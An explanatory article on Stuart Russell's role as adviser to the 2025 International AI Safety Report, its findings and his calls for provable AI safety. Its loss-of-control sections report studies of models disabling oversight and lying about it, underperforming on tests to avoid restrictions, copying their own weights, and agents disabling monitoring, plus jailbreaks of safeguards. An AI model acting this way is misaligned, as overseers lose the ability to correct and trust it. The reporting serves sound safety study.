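# Stuart Russell and the 2025 International AI Safety Report

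## What was the International AI Safety Report, and what was Russell's part in it?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence about advanced AI. It deals only with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. It covers what current systems can do, what harm they and their successors might cause, and which techniques exist for limiting that harm. The UK government published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, twelve days before governments, AI companies and researchers met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the project. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts with the work, including Stuart Russell, whom it lists as one of 32 senior advisers.

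Russell is a British-born professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, and he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which researches AI safety. According to the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell* profile, he also works on autonomous weapons and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2025. He is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its own conference in Paris just before the summit. By the time Bengio's project began, Russell had been arguing for years, most fully in his book *Human Compatible*, that the usual way of building AI could lead to people losing control of it.

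### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed the report on 26 October 2023, a few days before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. The countries at the summit accepted the idea. On the summit's last day, 2 November, Sunak announced that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio would be the chair (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

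The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a statement issued the same day, sets out the terms of the commission. Bengio's team was to summarise the best existing research and produce nothing new. It was to identify priorities for further research but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. That last restriction matters when comparing the report with Russell, who makes fairly drastic recommendations.

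Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank that later reviewed a draft of the full report, drew the same parallel, writing that experience with climate change suggests a shared, science-based picture is an important first step toward collective action. The report's purpose is therefore similar to the IPCC's, but its process is quite different. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and a full round of its assessments takes years. Bengio's team had about six months to produce a first version, and the governments' nominees could advise on the text but not block any of it.

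That first version, the Interim Report, came out in May 2024 and had 75 contributors. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, says it was delivered on 22 May at the AI Seoul Summit. In a closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explained that the short timetable had forced hard choices about procedure and scope. He had limited input to the writers, the senior advisers, outside experts on particular sections and a very small set of civil society organisations. He had deliberately kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. For the full report, he called on both companies and civil society to submit evidence.

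Work on the full report stopped on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much stronger than any earlier model's, and Bengio added a chair's note about them before publication.

### Who did what

Bengio was one of the 96. Another 30 wrote the report: Sören Mindermann as scientific lead, Daniel Privitera as lead writer, and a writing group of 28. The Expert Advisory Panel had 33 members, one each for 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, the association of mostly rich economies. The other 32 were the senior advisers.

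Only the panel members were nominated by the 30 countries, the UN, the EU, and the OECD. Under the project's rules, Bengio himself appointed the writers and senior advisers, so Russell took part as an academic chosen by Bengio and did not represent a government. The American nominee was Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Accounts of the launch sometimes blur these groups. For example, Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, describes all 96 experts as "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD".

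Two other groups, not counted among the 96, worked on the report. The first was a secretariat of ten, eight from the UK government's AI Safety Institute and two from Mila, which ran the project. It also advised Bengio on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the UK government had agreed to the complete independence of the scientists writing the report. The second group, the outside reviewers, consisted of 19 civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Royal Society, and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is on the 2026 list of reviewers but not the 2025 one.

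The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), dated 1 February 2024, sets out principles and procedures for both the Interim Report and the full report, and the UK government (2025) later confirmed that the team had followed them. These rules gave the chair final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version".

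Under the rules, the chair appoints senior advisers to give "direction, advice, and support to the writing group". The publication lists their names, and they share credit as contributors. The rules include no procedure for advisers to direct the writers. They set no schedule of adviser meetings and give advisers no vote, no right to see a near-final draft and no way to record an objection.

Panel members had most of these things. They were to meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, and to give feedback on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus among them. If that failed, Bengio decided, but a panel member who still disagreed after seeing the near-final text could have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, used this right in the Interim Report. He objected that its general tone was "excessively negative"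 and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. If Russell had thought the same text too mild, he would have had no equivalent right to record his disagreement in the report, though he could have told the writers or the press.

The advisers' job sounds more like a journal referee's in the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which describes the 2026 process. Outside specialists read early drafts first. The senior advisers, the panel, and representatives of industry and civil society then review a consolidated draft. The writers and the chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". The 2025 process may have been looser or closer, but the earlier rules also had advisers comment and other people decide.

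### Russell's name in each edition

Russell has been an adviser from the start. He is listed in the Interim Report of 2024, the full report of 2025 and the second full edition. Between full editions, the team now publishes shorter Key Updates, because Bengio thinks the field moves too fast for a yearly report. Russell is also listed as an adviser in both updates from 2025. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers capabilities and risks, and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards.

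| Publication | Date | Senior advisers | Russell among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 26 | Yes |
| First full report | January 2025 | 32 | Yes |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 23 | Yes |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 23 | Yes |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 24 | Yes |

Nine of the 32 advisers listed in January 2025 were gone by October, including Percy Liang of Stanford and Russell's Berkeley colleague Dawn Song. Russell is one of sixteen people who appear in all five lists. We can reasonably infer that he thought the project was worth lending his name to and that nothing in the first edition put him off continuing. We can't infer more than that from his staying, because the other fifteen include people who see AI risk very differently from him.

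*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research priorities drawn partly from the International AI Safety Report. Russell and Bengio both sit on its steering committee. The committee's members and everyone attending the conference behind the document received the draft for comment.

### What the listing shows

The first full report states in a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. The Interim Report has the same wording. By the Second Key Update, the wording had softened slightly to say that the text does not "necessarily" represent those views. Both versions cover Russell, so no sentence of the report can be read as his opinion merely because his name is at the front.

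The make-up of the advisory group suggests that the disclaimer is more than a routine legal formality. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, joined the senior advisers for the full report. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about the risks of AI and the hype around it, had been an adviser since the Interim Report. He is among the better-known sceptics of claims that AI threatens human survival, and the report could not have endorsed both his view and Hinton's on that question. The advisers also included economists, such as Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund, and specialists in law and public policy, for whom loss of control over AI is not the main professional concern.

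This mixture was intended. The principles of February 2024 called for experts "across a breadth of views" and for reports that set out where experts disagree, and why. In the full report, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author and a member of the writing group, considered this the report's main value. In Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he says that a consensus among people with "wildly different opinions" is valuable, and that it is useful to lay out where they still differ. He also complains that the wider debate has recently shifted away from evidence and toward "speculation and existential risks". Russell, who is also named in the report, has spent much of the past decade arguing that the existential risk is real.

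There appears to be no public record of what Russell contributed, including which drafts he read, what changes he asked for, or whether the writers made them. The best reason to think he may have had some influence is that Bengio let very few people outside the writing group comment on the Interim Report, and the senior advisers were the largest body among them apart from the panel. This gave Russell an opportunity to influence the report, but it does not connect him with any passage, including the one on loss of control, which readers who know his work might be most tempted to attribute to him.

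Such silence about an adviser's contributions is normal, though writers' contributions can sometimes be traced. Ali reports that Kapoor led the section on open models, which developers release for anyone to download. Kapoor argued there for judging such models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add beyond that of existing technology. His example was a class exercise at MIT in which a language model helped to plan a bioweapon, using information that was also on Wikipedia. Ali's article names two of the senior advisers, Narayanan and Edward Felten, also of Princeton, but attributes no part of the text to either.

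## What did the report conclude?

In the January 2025 report, Bengio and his co-writers concluded that general-purpose AI was improving fast, that it was already causing several kinds of harm, and that every known method of limiting the harm had serious gaps. The contributors held views as far apart as Hinton's and Narayanan's, and the report concluded only that progress in the coming years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. It did not cover AI's benefits, narrow AI built for a single task, or autonomous weapons, a subject Russell works on.

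The report records what experts thought two years ago. The Key Updates of late 2025 and the February 2026 edition have since revised much of it.

### What general-purpose AI can do

In 2019 the most advanced language model, GPT-2, could not always count to ten. By late 2024 its successors could write short programs and converse in many languages. On hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, they matched people with PhDs in the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on those questions in June 2023, slightly better than guessing, and its o1-preview scored 70% in September 2024. Most experts agreed that the same systems could not consistently avoid false statements, do useful housework through a robot, or carry out a programming project lasting several days.

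Much of the improvement came from scaling, which means training each generation of models with more computing power ("compute") and data. Bengio's team estimated that training compute for leading models was growing about 4x a year and training datasets 2.5x. If the trend continued, some models would use roughly 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Better algorithms were also cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year.

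The International AI Safety Report concluded that chips, electricity and data would probably allow this growth until 2030, but that its effect on performance was less certain. The "scaling laws" that link compute to performance are patterns in past results, and they may not hold for much larger models. Some researchers expected scaling to produce roughly human-level AI, while others thought that current systems relied too heavily on memorised patterns and would need new ideas.

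Developers had also found a second use for extra compute, called inference scaling, in which a trained model does more computation on each problem. The model may write a long "chain of thought" that splits the problem into steps and tries several approaches, or it may produce many answers from which the software picks one. Two studies found that ability rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain. OpenAI built its o1 model to work through chains of thought, and it scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. The extra computation makes each answer more expensive.

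The o3 results, which came too late for the main text, suggested that this approach could produce further gains. In his chair's note, Bengio wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some very hard tests. It had also made a breakthrough on an abstract-reasoning test that he had thought was out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to keep it in mind when reading the risk assessments. He added that there was no public information yet about how o3 handled real, open-ended work.

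Developments over the following year largely confirmed what he had said. In the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio reported that several models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the biggest gains now came from letting models use more computation while answering and from new techniques applied after their initial training. The best agents, which plan and act with little supervision, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person over two hours. A year earlier, they had reached that success rate only on tasks that take a person 18 minutes. In a simulated software company, however, the best agents finished only 30% of 175 office tasks.

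In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that training compute was growing about 5x a year and projected that, on current trends, agents would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. That projection already looks slow, because at the end of 2026 agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily with that reliability. *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review (Benaich, 2026), describes agents doing valuable work in science as well. No public estimate appears to settle whether the largest training runs have reached the projected hundredfold increase.

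### What risks it brings

The International AI Safety Report sorted risks into three classes by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, beyond what any single model can do. Each class included harms that people were already suffering and others for which evidence was only starting to appear.

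| Class | Established by January 2025 | Evidence only emerging |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks |
| Malfunctions | Biased outputs, unreliable answers | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Privacy violations | Large-scale effects on jobs |

A harm counted as "established" if researchers had documented it, even if they had not measured it. Incident reports about fake content were common, for example, but there were no reliable statistics on how often it hurt people. Privacy violations were included although researchers had found no evidence that they were widespread. Experts disagreed far more about the emerging risks. Some thought they were decades away, and others thought that AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

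Some of the most striking new evidence concerned biological weapons. In OpenAI's tests, evaluators rated o1's plans for producing such weapons above plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats, and it raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". A company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product, so the finding deserves some weight. But it concerned only written plans, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. OpenAI did not test whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance.

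The October 2025 Key Update reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people make such weapons, though neither had definitive evidence of this. Google DeepMind also took extra precautions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment was holding attackers back.

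The evidence on hacking changed more. In January 2025 it came largely from tests, in which AI could handle tasks of low and medium complexity. By February 2026 criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government later asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. Defenders have also benefited. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of a security researcher who used GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, before attackers did. Neither the 2025 report nor its successor settled whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

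The first report warned that many people could lose their current jobs, though many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. The 2026 edition found no effect on overall employment so far, but it found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

The largest change in the 2026 report was to its list of risks. After consultation, the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, though it did not claim these problems were solved. Bengio argued that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new UN scientific panel could cover the broader effects. The team also added a section on human autonomy, which covers people's reliance on AI tools and companions. The series now focuses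 more on the less certain risks, which are also the ones its contributors disagree about most.

### The trade-off over open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, so that anyone can download and run the model. Bengio's team saw benefits in this, because outside researchers can look for flaws, and small companies or speakers of minority languages can adapt a model they could never afford to train. Training Google's Gemini, for instance, cost an estimated $191 million in compute alone.

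The same access lets people remove a model's safeguards or retrain it for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot revoke that access. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, among the most advanced open models of 2024, fits on a USB stick.

The International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that policymakers should judge openness by marginal risk, the test that Kapoor favoured. The marginal risk varied by type of harm. An early study found that chatbots from 2023 gave people little help with biological weapons beyond what they could find online, but open image generators had led to a significant increase in sexual abuse images. The test also has a weakness, which the report compared to boiling a frog. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, regulators could approve every one and still end up with an unacceptable level of risk, unless they first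 set a fixed limit on the total.

In the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. They also reported that when developers try to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, others can undo this by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. The gap has since become quite small. In October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a leading index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Newer closed models have pulled ahead again, but a lag of some months limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve, because an attacker may only have to wait for an open model to catch up.

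### What can reduce the risks

The 2025 International AI Safety Report concluded that no safety technique it reviewed was sufficient by itself. Developers mostly tested models through "spot checks" of behaviour in selected situations, which can miss dangers that appear in ordinary use. Users found ways around o1's safety training within days of its release. Researchers could rarely explain why a model had produced a particular answer, and methods for training safer models were unreliable. Moderately skilled users could often get past the filters on a finished product. The report therefore described "defence in depth", in which developers combine several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

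The International AI Safety Report also identified obstacles that better engineering would not remove. Companies shared little information about their systems, especially before release, and competition gave them a reason to spend less time on safety.

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before. But skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. The February 2026 edition added that models could more often distinguish tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous capability before release. Most safety measures remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

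### The evidence dilemma

Weak tests and fast progress create what the report called the evidence dilemma. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready. The report's example was students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of capable chatbots appearing. A school that waited for good data would have got it only after the cheating had already spread. A biological attack would be much harder to recover from than a year of AI-written essays.

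The report described two policy responses that might ease the dilemma. One is an early warning system with triggers, often called "if-then commitments". A developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and promises particular safeguards if they appear. For example, one company committed to layered defences once a model could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in producing weapons of mass destruction.

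The other response is to require evidence of safety before release. The developer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use, as aerospace and railway companies already do. This differs from a trigger system mainly when the evidence is unclear. A trigger system allows release after a test that finds nothing, even if the test was poor, whereas a safety-case rule requires the developer to show that the test was good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI moved some way towards the stricter standard in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger.

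Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma at the centre of the 2026 edition but gave a stronger warning about acting early, saying that hasty measures could be harmful or become entrenched. Governments have since faced this choice. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. A short delay like this provides some evidence with only a modest downside, provided that the tests can detect what they are designed to detect.

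The 2025 report left policymakers to decide which response to choose and how cautious to be, as its commission required, and the 2026 edition does the same. Its writers were willing to say when a policy would not work, for instance that a rule requiring robust watermarks on the output of open-weight models was unenforceable because users could remove the watermarks. But they did not say whether a government should restrict such models, require safety cases, or stop a company from training a more powerful system.

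## Where does the report agree with Russell, and where does it stop short of him?

The report largely agrees with Russell about how people could lose control of AI. Both describe capable machines that pursue the wrong goal and therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting them. But Bengio's team described a risk of unknown size and left governments to choose a response, while Russell thinks governments should refuse to permit a system's release until its developers show that it is safe.

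### Russell's argument

AI researchers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and left it to find the best way to achieve it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that this becomes dangerous once the machine is capable enough, because people cannot write down everything they care about and the machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too.

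A weak machine with a bad objective does little damage, because its owner can switch it off and try again. A more capable machine could foresee being switched off and prevent it, even without malice or a survival instinct. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

Russell's remedy is to build machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. He and three Berkeley colleagues modeled this as the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot does not know U, the action's value to the person. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot lets the person decide, the person allows the action when U is positive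 and stops it when U is negative. Letting the person decide is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than either alternative.

Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. If it were certain about U, it would gain nothing by waiting. The argument also assumes that the person judges the action correctly. A robot that expects its owner to make frequent mistakes has less reason to defer.

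Companies do not build language models this way, and Russell's more basic complaint about those models is that nobody understands how they work. He made it at a public discussion in Paris, and Bello (2024) published a transcript in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*. Russell compared companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on general AI, with no plan for controlling it, to someone piling up enriched uranium with no idea how to stop it exploding.

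He was equally blunt in AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), an interview dated 6 February, four days before the summit. He said that AI systems much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, so governments must demand guarantees in the form of "either statistical evidence or mathematical proof" that others can check.

Most of the interview was about weapons. Russell warned that terrorists could buy small autonomous weapons by the million and tell them to kill everyone of a certain age, religion or ethnic group. He hoped the UN General Assembly would call for a ban. Because the International AI Safety Report excludes autonomous weapons, it neither supports nor contradicts him on this point.

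### How people could lose control

Bengio's team distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand decisions to systems that are too fast or complicated to oversee, or that they trust too much. In the active kind, systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making it hard to shut them down. The 2025 report deals mainly with the active kind, which would require systems that can undermine control and actually do so.

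The International AI Safety Report lists ten abilities that might matter in combination if an AI system had them, including making and carrying out plans, deceiving people, hacking, copying itself to other computers and developing better AI. Experts did not know which combination would be enough, and this would depend partly on the safeguards in place. OpenAI carried out or commissioned tests of o1 for all ten. One outside evaluator found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning achieving a goal by evading oversight.

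Experts nonetheless agreed in January 2025 that existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. The necessary capabilities were unlikely to appear within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule that out.

A system might undermine control because someone told it to, and some AI researchers believe that humanity should give way to superior machines. But most of the debate is about misalignment, in which a system behaves in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. One major cause is the problem Russell describes, which the report calls goal misspecification. In one study, researchers trained a model to write summaries using ratings from people who had little time to check them. The summaries became more convincing but no more accurate, and often contained fake quotations that the raters believed.

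The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the training signal is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. This adds to Russell's worry, because it means developers could specify a goal perfectly and still get a system that pursues a different one.

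Bengio's team quoted Russell's line about the coffee to explain a group of mathematical results. Most goals are harder to achieve reliably if an overseer can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would usually have a reason to escape oversight. The team also described the weaknesses of these results. Some key models falsely assume that every way of generalising from the training data is equally likely. They also rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which researchers cannot directly observe in a language model and do not understand well.

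Russell's argument is strong if a machine has a fixed goal and plans well enough to pursue it. It is much less clear whether today's training methods will produce such machines.

Russell and Bengio's team differ in tone partly because they describe AI behaviour differently. Russell told Bello that AI systems already lie to people on purpose. His example was a test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was visually impaired so the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. Bengio's team defined deception by its effect, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, and made no claim about human-like thought.

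The International AI Safety Report recorded disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the harm could be so great. The possible outcomes included human extinction, though researchers had described only in general terms how that might happen. The report also pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Russell told AFP that extinction "could" result, which fits within this range of opinion, but he does not accept the disagreement as a reason to let companies proceed.

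### Russell's work in the references

The 2025 report cites at least seven works that Russell wrote or co-wrote. His textbook with Norvig and *Human Compatible* are among the sources for the growing concern about loss of control. The report also cites *Human Compatible* in its account of passive loss of control, along with a 2023 paper in which Andrew Critch and Russell classify society-wide risks from AI. That paper is also a source for the possibility that humanity could end up marginalised or extinct, as is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. Russell co-wrote the article, but his name is missing from the reference list because the entry is shortened.

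For proposals to build AI with guaranteed safety, the report cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Russell, Bengio and others. Of the remaining two works, one concerns the regulation of advanced AI agents, and the other concerns a proposal to require companies to provide a way of detecting a model's output before they release the model.

These citations show that the writers knew Russell's work, but they don't show that he shaped the passages. Bengio co-wrote four of the seven works and had the final say over the text, and Dalrymple was also a senior adviser. Either could have suggested the passage on guaranteed safety.

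### Who has to prove what

That passage describes a design with three parts. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, a "world model" predicts what would happen if the AI took a particular action, and a verifier checks the prediction against the specification and blocks the action if it would cause harm. Unlike spot checks, a mathematical guarantee might also hold in situations nobody has tested.

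The International AI Safety Report described this as promising but found that nobody had made it work for general-purpose AI. There was no practical way to get even an approximate guarantee, and getting one might require a very different kind of system. The report concluded that regulation of current systems would have to focus on reducing harm through better training and development.

Russell draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thinks a company should not release a system that it cannot show is safe. His model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies provide evidence of safety before they sell a medicine. He told Bello that suing companies afterwards is no substitute, because the damage can exceed anything they could pay. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had just disabled computers around the world. Russell guessed that the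 losses were around $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten, but the company's contract limited its liability to a refund.

Russell accepted that it was too difficult, for now, to write a rule defining safety for a system that can do almost anything. He proposed starting with "red lines" that no system may cross. An AI system should not copy itself, break into other computers or advise terrorists on making biological weapons.

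The report and Russell therefore differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is missing. The report leaves governments to resolve the evidence dilemma, whereas Russell would make the developer wait. The report's commission barred its writers from recommending policies, so their silence on his view does not mean they rejected it.

### What a guarantee would take

Russell gave AFP no figure for how safe a system must be, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total.

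Even a failure rate of one in a million might be too high. If people used the system ten million times a day, that rate would mean ten failures a day, which may be tolerable for rude answers but not for help with a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. But attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

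Russell made a similar point in Paris. He said that a test in the real world could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, and that a capable system might notice that a simulated test was not real. He said his group had got a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse by making 20 or 30 invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower. He concluded that "testing is just the wrong way of thinking about this" and called for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. He noted that Airbus uses it extensively for the software that flies its planes.

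But a proof is only as reliable as its specification and its model of the world. Russell himself argues that people cannot fully specify what they want, which makes "harm" hard to specify too. Red lines reduce this problem but don't remove it. A rule against self-copying is fairly easy to state precisely, but a rule against helping terrorists is harder because whether an answer breaks it depends on who is asking and why.

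One objection is that no company can provide such guarantees for today's models, so Russell's rule would amount to a ban. He does not deny the difficulty. If companies say they do not know how to keep their systems within the red lines, he told Bello, governments should answer, "that's tough. Come back when you do know how". He imagined a company that had spent 30 years breeding giant birds to carry passengers, but the birds kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. No aviation regulator would license the birds just because the company had spent so much on them.

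This is a good answer to companies that plead hardship, but it does not address the benefits of AI that people would have to give up while they waited, or the developers in countries without the rule, who could carry on. The comparison with medicines also supports a weaker standard than a "cast-iron" one, because regulators approve drugs based on trials with limited numbers of patients and accept some serious side effects if the benefits are large enough.

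The better today's opaque models get, the more a government gives up by insisting on systems that someone can verify. Russell guessed in Paris that the current approach would level off, partly because developers were running out of good text to train on, and that they would need other methods. It has not levelled off so far. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that extra training compute was still improving models.

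### The evidence since January 2025

The 2026 edition still found that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It also added a third condition, that people must deploy the system where it has the opportunity to do harm. An AI that can rent computers and move money is more dangerous than the same AI limited to answering customers' questions.

The experimental evidence had become more worrying. Bengio and colleagues reported that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models did worse on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights to new servers, which is one of Russell's red lines. But these were laboratory settings, often designed to provoke such behaviour, and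 the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

The report also described long-term autonomous operation as a missing capability, though the length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so this is less reassuring than it was. AI companies' agents also misbehaved outside the laboratory during 2026, in some cases by weakening their developer's safety monitoring, as ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

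This evidence supports Russell's doubts about testing but does less to settle how likely a catastrophe is. The 2026 report could not specify how dangerous a model must be to justify mandatory safeguards. It did note that researchers were developing safety cases meant to show, with high confidence, that a model is unlikely to subvert the controls on it.

A safety case puts some of the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants, but it can rest on much weaker evidence than a proof or a statistical bound. He also wants governments to set the standard and refuse permission to any company that doesn't meet it.

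## What did Russell say about the report and the Paris summit, and was he right?

Russell called the draft of the Paris statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" because it did not address catastrophic risks. He was right about the omission. The final text did not address these risks either, which broke with what governments had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. It is harder to judge how serious the omission was. Russell does not seem to have commented publicly on the International AI Safety Report itself, and we can't infer his opinion of it from his anger at the summit.

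### The week in Paris

Bengio presented the report in Paris on 6 February 2025, the day Russell opened IASEAI's first conference at the OECD's headquarters. Russell told the audience that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but that it was "currently pursuing a third option". According to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, he compared the situation to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards.

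More than 40 talks followed over two days. Hinton argued by video link that language models understand words in much the way people do and can share what they learn far faster. Bengio, speaking for himself and not for the report, argued for "tool AI", meaning tightly constrained systems, instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of thinking. So did Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

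Forrester found an "overwhelming consensus" among the conference's leading speakers that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. This is less impressive than it sounds because the conference had mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, according to a representative of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, who attended (*IASEAI '25*, 2025).

Russell closed the conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). IASEAI asked governments to recognise the significance of recent advances in AI, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and fund more public research. It also called for global cooperation and binding safety standards. The call for binding standards went furthest, because the earlier summits had produced only voluntary commitments.

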